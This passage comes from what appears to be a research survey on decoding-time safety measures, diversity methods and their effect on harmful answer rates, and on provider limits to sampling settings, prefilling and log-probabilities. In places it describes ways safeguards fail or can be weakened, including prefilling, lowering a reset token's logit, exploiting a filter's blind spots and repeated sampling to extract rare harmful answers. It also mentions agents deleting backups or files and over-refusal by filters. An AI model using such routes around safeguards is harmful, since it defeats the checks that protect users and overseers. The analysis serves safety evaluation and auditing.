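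The researchers trained base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with and without backtracking, on otherwise identical data. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts and sampled answers to each prompt repeatedly, which is unusual in this field. The table gives the share of prompts with an unsafe answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | One answer at T = 1 | At least one of ten at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
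| Gemma, ordinary training | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma, backtracking | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama, backtracking | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 raised ordinary Llama's harm rate by nine percentage points, but the backtracking version's by only 1.3. This makes sense if much of the extra harm comes from responses that happen to start badly, which the backtracking model can discard and start over.

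The last column also shows roughly how failures cluster by prompt. If every prompt had a 2.8% harm rate, 25% of prompts would produce an unsafe answer within ten samples, rather than the 16% in the table. Fitting a Beta distribution to each Llama model gives a correlation between copies of about 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.15 with backtracking. Harm was therefore much rarer with backtracking and perhaps slightly more correlated, though the difference in correlation is small enough to be sampling error.

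Backtracking Llama reset on half of the harmful prompts. Ordinary Llama gave unsafe answers to far fewer of them, so many resets were false alarms. On these prompts, users waited about one second longer for the first useful token, and the server produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Resets almost never happened on ordinary tasks. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit removed most of the slowdown with little loss of safety, but subtracting 20 doubled the harm rate, so whoever controls decoding can also weaken the safeguard.

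Starting again is wasteful if one sentence goes wrong after several pages. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead trains a model to return to any earlier point and replace only the offending part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation, then outputs a token specifying how far to go back. The paper also reports that a model trained on data like the earlier method's gave significantly worse answers in a general chat test.

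### Checks during and after the answer

Backtracking fails if the model never produces the reset token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) forces a check at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. The software makes a temporary branch of the answer and inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on that branch. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it deletes the branch and lets the original answer continue.

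A version that uses less compute skips the 20 tokens and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted tokens. In training tests, this classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy.

The main evaluation gave models the beginning of a harmful answer and measured whether they stopped. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any test set. Extra training to refuse partway through an answer raised the rate to between 47% and 61%, and the classifier raised it to nearly 100%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, but over 95% after 500 when the 20-token check was on.

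Zhang and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but writing 20 extra tokens for every 100 can increase generation by as much as a fifth. "Negligible" therefore describes the classifier better than the branch. Long harmful texts are also easy to catch, whereas a check every 100 tokens may come too late when the dangerous part of an answer is one short line.

Chang and colleagues propose RISA, which acts only after the answer is complete. Fixed rules or a classifier give the prompt a risk score, and a text search looks for refusal phrases in the answer. If the score is high and the model didn't refuse, the software substitutes a standard refusal. If the score is low and the model did refuse, the software has it answer again with safety guidance. In all other cases, the software leaves the answer unchanged.

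The researchers tested three small models with greedy decoding and one answer per prompt. Each cell shows the result before and after adding RISA.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to HarmBench requests | 20% → 7% | 29% → 2% | 6% → 1% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest questions | 12% → 15% | 4% → 14% | 7% → 13% |
| Refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests | 26% → 24% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 46% |

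Generation took up to 10% longer, not counting the time needed to score the prompts. Many of the new refusals did little to prevent harm. On another set of 200 requests that models should refuse, RISA replaced 121 of Llama's answers, although the judges had rated only about six of the original answers unsafe.

The Qwen2.5 figures also show a weakness in the search for refusal phrases. On HarmBench, the search found no refusal in 55 answers, and RISA replaced 53 of them. Yet a judge model classified about 20 of the 200 final answers as non-refusals. The text search must have mistaken most of these for refusals, and they probably include most of the remaining unsafe answers.

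### Reasoning models and agents

Evidence on reasoning models is limited. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al.) tested two, GPT-OSS and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the Qwen model, the 20-token check worked less well, but the classifier still caught nearly everything. The model's internal state apparently contained information about harm even when the model didn't go on to refuse. But the test only measured whether a check could interrupt harmful text written in advance, so it doesn't show how often the models would have produced such text through their own reasoning.

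A method that changes only the first two tokens seems a poor fit for reasoning models, because those tokens begin the thinking rather than the answer. A filter that checks the thinking could stop it too early, because a model may need to describe a danger before deciding to refuse, and the filter could react to that description.

None of the evaluations described here tested agents that use tools, and it isn't obvious that the results would apply to them. Whether a delete command does harm depends on which file it removes, so a classifier given only the text can't always detect the harm. It would need information about the files, and training labels based on what happened to them.

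An agent's tool calls need to be checked before each one runs, rather than every 100 tokens, because software can discard a harmful sentence the user hasn't seen but can't discard a deletion that has already happened. Frequent checks also interrupt more safe runs. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of safe steps, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of safe runs with 50 steps. Loosening the filter reduces these interruptions but lets more harmful steps through.

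### Shared blind spots

When all copies of a model use the same filter, it lowers each copy's harm rate, but the copies also share its mistakes. Suppose the model has a harm rate of 10% in every context, and the filter stops 95% of harmful answers. The average harm rate falls to 0.5%. If the filter misses harmful answers at random, 1,000 copies in any shared context produce about five harmful answers. If it catches everything in 19 contexts out of 20 and nothing in the other, the copies produce about 100 harmful answers in that context and none in the rest. The correlation between two copies' harmful answers is zero when the misses are random and about 0.1 when they are concentrated in one context out of 20.

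Repeated sampling reverses which filter looks worse. After 100 samples per context, the filter with random misses has let through at least one harmful answer in 39% of contexts, compared with 5% for the filter with a blind spot. But an attacker who can find the blind spot gets a harmful answer on 10% of attempts, the same rate as with no filter.

RISA is closer to the second case because its risk score depends only on the prompt. If it scores a dangerous prompt too low, it does so for every copy and every sample. A filter that reads the partial answer can give different results for different samples, so its misses may be less concentrated. But if its training data left out some type of harm, it will probably miss most answers of that type, however they are worded. Einbinder and colleagues found that their filter beat controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons when they added random noise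 to its estimates. This suggests that the filter tolerates random errors, but the test didn't cover errors that recur whenever a certain subject comes up.

Evaluations can have the same blind spot. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to label the classifier's training data and judge the final answers. The backtracking study used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to select training examples and grade the results. If the judge model misclassifies a type of harmful answer as safe, the filter may learn the same error, and the test will count it as a success.

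A second filter helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful answers would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same ones. Xu and colleagues suggest another option: randomly choosing SafeDecoding's α and the number of tokens it affects. This could make copies behave differently in borderline contexts and make the defence harder to predict. It wouldn't help where the expert's probabilities match the original model's, because the score then equals p whatever α is.

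## Training and prompting methods that restore diversity

A chat model that tells the same coffee joke every time can usually produce others if asked for five at once. Zhang and colleagues use this in verbalized sampling, their proposed remedy for mode collapse. The prompt asks for several answers, typically five, with a probability for each. The model might give joke A a probability of 0.35 and joke B 0.25. A separate program should then draw one joke at random, using those probabilities as weights, because models are poor at sampling from distributions they can describe.

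Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's output collapses to a different typical reply for each kind of prompt. A request for one joke typically gets the most familiar joke, while a request for a list gets a set of different jokes. Asking for a list with a probability for each joke produces something closer to the distribution learned in pretraining. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for US states with probabilities, the stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.13 from the frequencies of state names in a large web corpus. The divergence was 0.44 for a plain list, which gave every state equal weight, and 14.9 for repeated single answers.

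The method clearly increases variety, but a plain list often does nearly as well:

| Measure | Single answers | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating of variety, poems (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Human rating of variety, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Human rating of variety, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of valid answers found in 100 samples | 10% | 64% | 67% |
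| KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

For poems and stories, most of the gain in diversity came from the probabilities, while for jokes, factual questions and dice rolls, most of it came from asking for a list.

The dice result also makes any method that uses lists look better than it is, because the test pooled all the numbers. A model writing a list can avoid repeating numbers it has already written. Five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time, but a model whose lists never contained a repeat could still match a fair die perfectly in the pooled count. Drawing one number from each list would avoid this problem.

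Quality held up on average, but on poems the basic version of the method lowered the score for six of nine models, including a drop from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge, had the largest gain, from 60.6 to 69.7. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or continues the list over several turns, often scored better. Factual accuracy barely changed. On a set of short questions, the top answer was correct 33% of the time, compared with 31% for direct prompting.

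The prompt can also restrict the list to answers below a chosen probability. Lowering this limit generally made writing more varied, but lowering it far enough made more answers to factual questions wrong.

### Later tests of prompting

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of that gap apparently came from putting the instructions in the system prompt, since a plain request placed there covered only 76.3%. When the prompts were in the same position, asking for probabilities helped in three of four cases. These results make it hard to credit the probabilities, though asking for many answers in one reply clearly works.

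Rewording the prompt can also increase diversity. In their re-examination of the *Artificial Hivemind* results, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, with 15 models and 12 topics. Some asked for originality, one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The poet prompt increased diversity the most. Effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the embeddings spread, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within each model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

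The effect on ideas was smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% among answers that a language model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues claim more variety in the embeddings and less dominance by one idea, but not more ideas. They didn't test verbalized sampling or determine whether the new metaphors were good.

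### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues concluded that restoring diversity requires changes to training, partly because answers stayed similar with min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling rule's failure is weak evidence about other methods, particularly if that rule doesn't increase diversity.

Min-p only discards tokens, so at a fixed temperature it can't make the choice of the next token more varied. It may help by making high temperatures usable. In the earlier rainbow example, min-p at temperature 3 gives a more varied choice than ordinary sampling at temperature 1, but a much less varied one than ordinary sampling at temperature 3. A fair test has to compare diversity at equal quality.

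Nguyen and colleagues based their claims for min-p partly on human ratings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). In a separate account, Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that critique, say the original analysis left out a third of the ratings, used faulty statistical tests and misdescribed the raters' comments, which favoured a baseline more often than min-p. The critics' reanalysis found that min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues then added a second human study, with a different task and scoring guide, and interpreted it as confirming their result, but the critics found no advantage there either.

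The reanalysis is hard to dismiss because it used ratings from min-p's own developers, though this account of it comes from one side. Zhang and colleagues report that raising the min-p threshold made poems from two models more varied, even though discarding more tokens should make them less varied.

### Preference training that rewards rare answers

A developer can change which answers preference training favours. Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The preferred answer has to be rare as well as good, and the rejected one is common and of lower quality.

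*Diverse, not Short* (2025) also selects pairs for both diversity and quality, but the two answers in each pair can differ in length by at most five words. Many diversity measures depend on length, so without this control a model could improve its score just by writing shorter or longer answers.

Another approach adds a bonus for novelty to the reward. The simplest bonus is −λ ln π_ref(y | x), which is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives. Adding it to the typicality bias model changes the optimum to:

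π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + (α − λ)/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If the bonus's weight λ equals α, the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, the bonus exactly cancels that preference. If λ is larger, training flattens the reference distribution, and the quality term has to exclude answers that are rare because they are bad. Rewards for semantic novelty measure rarity by meaning instead, so a reworded copy of a common joke gets little or no bonus.

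### Fine-tuning on a target distribution

Supervised fine-tuning can restore diversity with no change to its objective if the training data has the right variety. Skobelev and colleagues explain why it may still miss the target when data is scarce. For a choice of one token, the collision ratio averaged over repeated training runs is:

average ratio = 1 + (variance between runs + squared bias + alignment) / C_human

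The first two terms make the model too repetitive. The third, the alignment term, measures whether the model's average error favours already common answers, and it can have either sign. Suppose 90% of people say yes, and half of the training runs produce a model that says yes 80% of the time while the other half produce one that always says yes. The runs average the correct 90%, but the ratio is 1.02, which is slightly too repetitive. If the starting model was more varied than people, the alignment term can outweigh the other two.

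More data reduces these errors, as the earlier survey results showed, but the developer has to collect answers that vary as much as the target population's do.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model with explicit mode tokens, which condition the answer on a chosen mode. A developer can use these tokens to request variety directly, but a safety tester would have to sample every mode, since one could have a much higher harm rate than the rest.

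### Keeping entropy up during RLVR

The oldest remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds η × H to the training objective, where H is the model's entropy and η sets the size of the bonus. If the bonus applied to whole answers, the optimal probability of each answer would be proportional to exp(r/η), where r is its reward. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. With two correct answers, one wrong answer and η = 0.2, each correct answer would have a probability of 49.8%, however rare it was at the start. But with 1,000 possible wrong answers, 77% of the probability would go to wrong answers. Language has far more bad continuations than good ones, so a bonus that is too large produces noise.

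Asymmetric clipping, or "clip-higher", raises the limit on how much one batch can increase a token's probability. Li and colleagues use a limit of 28% instead of the common 20%. After ten batches at the limit, a token that started at 1% would reach 11.8% instead of 6.2%. This lets rare tokens become likely faster, including harmful or mistaken ones if the reward favours them.

Li and colleagues' own method, ProGRPO, changes the advantage directly:

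new advantage = A_i + α × (confidence in the prompt − confidence in answer i)

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment. The method calculates confidence from the roughly 20% of tokens the model was least certain about, because the rest are nearly automatic. Suppose two correct answers both have an advantage of 0.58, α is 1, and confidence in the prompt is 0.5. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a new advantage of 0.18, and one with a confidence of 0.3 gets 0.78.

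ProGRPO raised average pass@1 and pass@32 in mathematics, but not on every test. With a 32-billion-parameter model, pass@1 was 1.9 percentage points lower than with GRPO on one benchmark and 3.0 points lower on another. On a programming benchmark, pass@16 was 54.1%, versus 53.8% with GRPO, so almost none of the gain in coverage carried over to programming.

These methods can also be fragile. Li and colleagues tested KL-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' remedies for entropy collapse, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with GRPO, its average pass@32 was 3.0 percentage points higher, but its pass@1 was 9.8 points lower. Li and colleagues say KL-Cov was sensitive to its settings and sometimes made training unstable.

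*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that lowers the probability, relative to a reference model, of answers the previous version of the model gave. The term works with both DPO and GRPO. The reported gains over the best alternatives were a modest 1.0% to 1.3% on three reasoning benchmarks.

Training can also optimise pass@k directly. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so for k = 8 a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 3.8, and one that it solves 80% of the time gets 0.0001. This moves effort towards hard problems and stops training from sharpening answers to easy ones. The drawback is lower reliability, since the objective gives almost no reward for improving from 80% to 100%. It also gives a rare correct answer no more weight than a common one to the same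 problem.

Diversity after reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. *PRISM* (2026) first gives a model a controllable way to vary its samples, then applies reinforcement learning. It reports that this preserved diversity in mathematics and coding, while diversity collapsed in models that started from standard fine-tuning.

### Whether harmful answers return

Training can make a model's answers more varied without making them more harmful. The entropy of its answers to a dangerous request is the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying, plus the average entropy within refusals and within compliant answers, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time and always in the same words. Training it to use eight equally likely refusals adds almost 3 bits of entropy, and the model still complies 1% of the time. Raising the compliance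 rate from 1% to 10% adds only 0.39 bits to the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying. A developer who measures only total diversity would therefore see a much larger change from the new refusals than from the tenfold increase in compliance.

A method can add variety among acceptable answers without making the model vary between acceptable and harmful ones if it leaves the decision to refuse unchanged. That decision usually happens early and often has a wide logit gap, while the wording of a refusal has many near-equal options. Fine-tuning on varied refusals should therefore add variety among acceptable answers. In Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues' experiment, models trained to write a fresh refusal for each request also gave fewer harmful answers than models trained on stock phrases.

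Methods that flatten every choice also flatten the choice between refusing and complying with a harmful request. If preference training has raised all probabilities to the power of 3, fully undoing this sharpening takes the cube root of the odds, so a 1% chance of compliance becomes 18%.

#### The safety test of verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 353 harmful prompts. The average refusal rate was 98.2% with direct prompting, between 97.5% and 97.9% with three versions of verbalized sampling, and 97.2% when asking for a plain list. In one example, the model's list had the variety a developer would want, with a flat refusal, a legal warning and an appeal to protect forests.

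The test rules out a collapse in safety, but not a meaningful increase in rare failures. In the largest drop in refusals for verbalized sampling, the share of answers that weren't refusals rose from 1.8% to 2.5%, an increase of more than 40% that could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size would require about 5,600 independent answers per method, but one answer per prompt from each model gives only 2,118.

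Average rates also don't predict the results of repeated sampling. If every prompt had the average non-refusal rate, the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in 100 samples would rise from 83% to 92%. If all the non-refusals came from a few prompts that the model never refuses, the share would rise only from 1.8% to 2.5%. A better test would sample each prompt many times before and after the change, and report each prompt's harm rate separately from the variety among its refusals. It should also cover the setting where the model is asked for unlikely answers, because an unlikely answer to a dangerous request may be harmful.

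#### Riskier methods

Mixing a base model into decoding looks riskier than changing the prompt. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines a base model with its aligned version during generation, to get the base model's variety with the aligned model's quality. But base models have had no refusal training. Suppose the harm rate on some request is 1% for the aligned model and 69% for the base model, about what Qi and colleagues measured for Llama 2. If the base model controls the opening of one answer in ten, and the opening determines whether the answer is harmful, the harm rate rises to 7.8%.

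Novelty rewards carry a similar risk. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, and count all refusals as one answer and all compliant responses as another. With no typicality bias and λ and β both at 0.1, the novelty bonus cancels the reference model's preference for refusal. A reward model that clearly penalises compliance will still keep the harm rate very low, but if it fails to detect the harm and scores both answers equally, the rate rises to 50%. Rewarding semantic novelty could be worse than rewarding novel wording, because all refusals mean roughly the same thing and a compliant answer differs from them in meaning.

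In RLVR, the effect depends on what the checker misses. In the earlier example of two bug fixes that both pass the tests, an entropy bonus pushes them towards equal probability, so the fix that also deletes a backup becomes more common if it started out rare and less common if it didn't start out rare but was the more likely of the two. A pass@k objective gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves, and on some of those the only answer that earns a reward may be a cheat.

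*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that too little research has examined how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous. One practical option is to use verbalized sampling and filter the list of responses before drawing from it. Suppose an agent clearing disk space lists five plans and gives a 5% probability to deleting files without asking. If 1,000 copies each draw a plan from that list, about 50 will delete the files, even if none would have done so with an ordinary prompt. But the list shows the bad plan before any copy acts, so software can remove it and draw from the other four.

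## What model providers let users control and see

Many of the experiments described so far required changing a model's temperature, writing the start of its answer or reading its token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do all three. Anthropic and OpenAI allow little of this on their newest models, so outside researchers can't repeat most of those experiments on them.

### Temperature, top-p and top-k

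Anthropic removed these settings in stages. In May 2025, it lowered the default top-p limit from 0.999 to 0.99 in its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), the change was meant to improve answers and reduce tool errors. Developers could still change the limit back. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, accepted a custom temperature or a custom top-p limit, but not both in one request.

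Even a change this small can remove a rare answer. If compliance has a probability of 0.5% and refusal 99.5%, the old limit keeps both, but the new one keeps only refusal.

Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, dropped the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. The table shows how the policy changed across other Claude models. It is based on Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and the company's guides for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2.

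| Model | Custom temperature, top-p or top-k | Prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |

Fable 5.2, the newest of these, launched on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). None of the guides gives a reason for removing the settings. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Sonnet 5 only advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead.

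OpenAI has a similar policy for its reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support a custom temperature, a custom top-p limit or log-probabilities, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). Some GPT-5 models accepted these settings when developers turned reasoning off, but Astra has no such option. The changelog gives no reason, and its November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention the settings. The *Create chat completion* reference page warns only that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

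Google has been more permissive, at least until recently. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0. An example in *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, the documentation for TanStack's third-party programming library, sends a temperature of 0.3 to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither example shows what Google's newest models accept. Google's guide to Gemini 3 recommended leaving the temperature at 1 because lower values could make the model repeat itself or reason less well.

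Anthropic's and OpenAI's silence means that these restrictions aren't evidence that either company considers temperature a safety risk.

The restrictions can also mislead researchers who don't notice them. A direct request with an unsupported setting usually fails. Requests from the coding tool Cursor failed this way when it kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud service, as its staff acknowledged in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. But OpenRouter ignores the unsupported settings for Opus 4.7. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would sample the same distribution three times and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

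### Prefilled answers and forced tool calls

Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue. Developers used it for ordinary purposes, such as getting a particular format, skipping an introduction or continuing an interrupted answer. Some also used it to avoid unwanted refusals, but Anthropic now says clear instructions are usually enough to prevent those.

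Prefilling matters for safety because models are far more likely to give a harmful answer once someone else has written its beginning, as Qi and colleagues found. Anthropic dropped prefilling before it dropped temperature. According to a repackaged *Model Migration Guide*, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 already rejected prefilling. Dropping it removes one way to get around a refusal, but Anthropic doesn't say in its guides whether that was the purpose.

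Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also no longer let a developer force the model to call a tool. Anthropic warns that the model may answer without calling one. That's inconvenient for a developer who needs the call, but an agent needs this freedom to decline a harmful step. Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a one-letter answer suppressed refusals. A forced tool call might do the same, but they didn't test it.

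### What log-probabilities can measure

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a token. Adding the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer, so a tester can calculate the chance of an answer too rare to appear in samples.

Suppose an agent should ask before deleting a folder, and a tester wants to know how often it will write one particular delete command instead. The command has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, each given the tokens before it:

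0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.00001

The log-probabilities are −6.91, −0.69, −0.92 and −3.00. They add up to about −11.5, which corresponds to the same probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester who relied on sampling would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

The calculation covers only that command, but changing an option or deleting the files one at a time produces a different text with the same effect. If 50 such commands were equally likely, the harm rate would be at least 1 in 2,000. The probability of any one harmful text is therefore a minimum for the harm rate, and adding the probabilities of other harmful texts raises it.

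If 3,000 runs contain no deletion, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the harm rate. With the probability of the single command as the lower limit, the harm rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

A tester who can also prefill answers can get a better estimate. In the example, the first token of the command has a probability of 0.001. The tester could start 100 runs with that token and let the agent continue. If 60 of them end in a deletion, the chance of a deletion that starts with that token, with any wording after it, is 0.001 × 0.6, or about 1 in 1,700. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 runs to have the same 95% chance of producing one such deletion. Deletions that start with a different token need a separate estimate.

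APIs that provide log-probabilities often return them only for the tokens the model generated and a few of the likeliest alternatives. If a command's first token has a probability of 0.001, it may not be on that list. Even if it is, the tester can't see what would follow it without prefilling or some other way to submit a complete text for scoring. The tester also needs to know whether the log-probabilities were calculated before or after truncation. Under a top-p limit of 0.99, the decoder might always discard that first token, which would make the true chance of the command zero.

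Reasoning models add a further difficulty because the answer depends on the thinking before it. The probability of a command is its average over all the lines of thinking the model might produce. Suppose that 1% of these lines lead to the command with a probability of 0.001, and the rest never do. The overall probability is 1 in 100,000, but a tester who scores the command after ten random lines of thinking has a 90% chance of missing every line that can lead to it. Users of Sonnet 5.5 can't search the full thinking for such lines, since Anthropic omits the text by default and offers summaries on request.

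### Why providers restrict log-probabilities

Log-probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that outsiders could recover part of the final layer of some commercial models through their public APIs. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

Log-probabilities also make it easier for a competitor to train an imitation of the model. If a model answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, one sampled answer shows only "yes" or "no". Estimating the split to within three percentage points would take about 900 samples, but one set of log-probabilities gives it exactly. Attackers can also use log-probabilities to tell whether a new prompt has made a harmful answer more likely before any harmful answer appears.

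These are good reasons for caution, but OpenAI hasn't said which, if any, explains the restriction on Astra. In the user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an API error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. The message includes no explanation, and the user reports still getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1.

### Fixed decoding as a safety measure

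Fixing the decoding settings has some safety benefits, whatever the provider's motive. Chouldechova and colleagues had to test 49 combinations of settings, while a provider that allows only one can test more prompts with the same effort. Fixing the settings also prevents users from choosing ones that make refusals less reliable, such as a high temperature.

But the same rule also prevents careful developers from lowering the temperature to make refusals more reliable. The protection may also be small in practice, since most refusals in Howard and colleagues' tests of open models persisted even at temperature 2.

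Users still have other settings that a provider needs to test. Anthropic now offers an "effort" setting, which *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes as the control for how deeply the model thinks and how much time and money that takes. Sonnet 5.5 has five effort levels, and developers can turn off the thinking before an answer at three of them, which makes eight combinations. More thinking could lead a model to detect a danger or to find reasons not to refuse, so testing at one level doesn't establish the harm rate at another. Results may not carry over between models either, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels after Sonnet 5.

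Fixed decoding also doesn't stop repeated sampling. Even someone limited to 100 requests a day has a 97% chance of getting, within a year, an answer that appears on average once in 10,000 samples. To prevent this, providers have to lower the rate of harmful answers or detect the attempts. Anthropic runs classifiers that can decline a request. For some requests, OpenAI checks Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

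Providers cannot enforce these controls once they release a model's weights. A developer can publish recommended settings with an open-weight model, as Google does for Gemma 4, but anyone who downloads the model can ignore them.

#### The cost to outside researchers

Nobody outside Anthropic can run a study like Larsen's on Sonnet 5.5, because the API rejects any request to change the temperature. It doesn't offer greedy decoding either, so researchers can't look for the repeatable answers that deterministic serving would allow.

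Replaying an agent's run is also harder. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return their thinking in signed blocks that work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's files, and an independent investigator replays the conversation from an unlinked account. The request succeeds, but the API drops the thinking before the model receives it, so the investigator measures the harm rate for a context that lacks the original thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an optional setting, available on some platforms, that reports each dropped block.

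When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's API labels the response as a refusal and can include a category, such as cyber or biological harm. A tester can use these labels to separate the classifier's decisions from refusals that the model writes. But developers can have declined requests retried automatically on another model, so a tester has to switch this feature off or record which model answered.

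Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model has changed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), users complained for weeks before Opus 4.7's release that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Anthropic denied making changes to redirect computing resources to other projects. Users could check a safety claim by regularly sampling answers to the same prompts, but they would need many answers when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 answers before the change and as many after it.

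### Access for auditors

A provider could avoid much of this drawback by giving approved auditors settings that it withholds from the public. Providers already have tiers of access, but these mainly unlock capabilities. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified, but it applies the same restrictions on temperature and prefilling to both models. OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier gives approved security teams models trained for tasks such as testing whether a vulnerability is exploitable, and OpenAI has another programme for life sciences research. Its changelog doesn't mention log-probabilities or sampling controls for either.

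Such tiers help security teams, but an auditor estimating a harm rate needs custom sampling settings, log-probabilities for submitted texts, and a model version that doesn't change during the audit. The auditor should also be able to test the model with and without its classifiers. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether a low harm rate comes entirely from a filter that misses some harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

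Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to their most capable models, including to logits where appropriate. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for disagreement about when an evaluation needs logits.

The main argument against wider access to log-probabilities is security, since they are as useful to someone copying the model as to an auditor. Contracts and limits on the number of requests reduce this risk. An auditor could also submit a list of harmful texts and have the provider calculate and return only their combined probability, rounded to the nearest power of ten. This would reveal far less about the model than raw log-probabilities.

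The auditor would then have to trust the provider's arithmetic, but could check it by including some harmless texts common enough to appear in ordinary samples. The provider would need to return more precise figures for these texts. If it reports a probability of 2% for one of them, that text should appear about 20 times in 1,000 samples, and a count below 11 or above 29 would be a reason to investigate.
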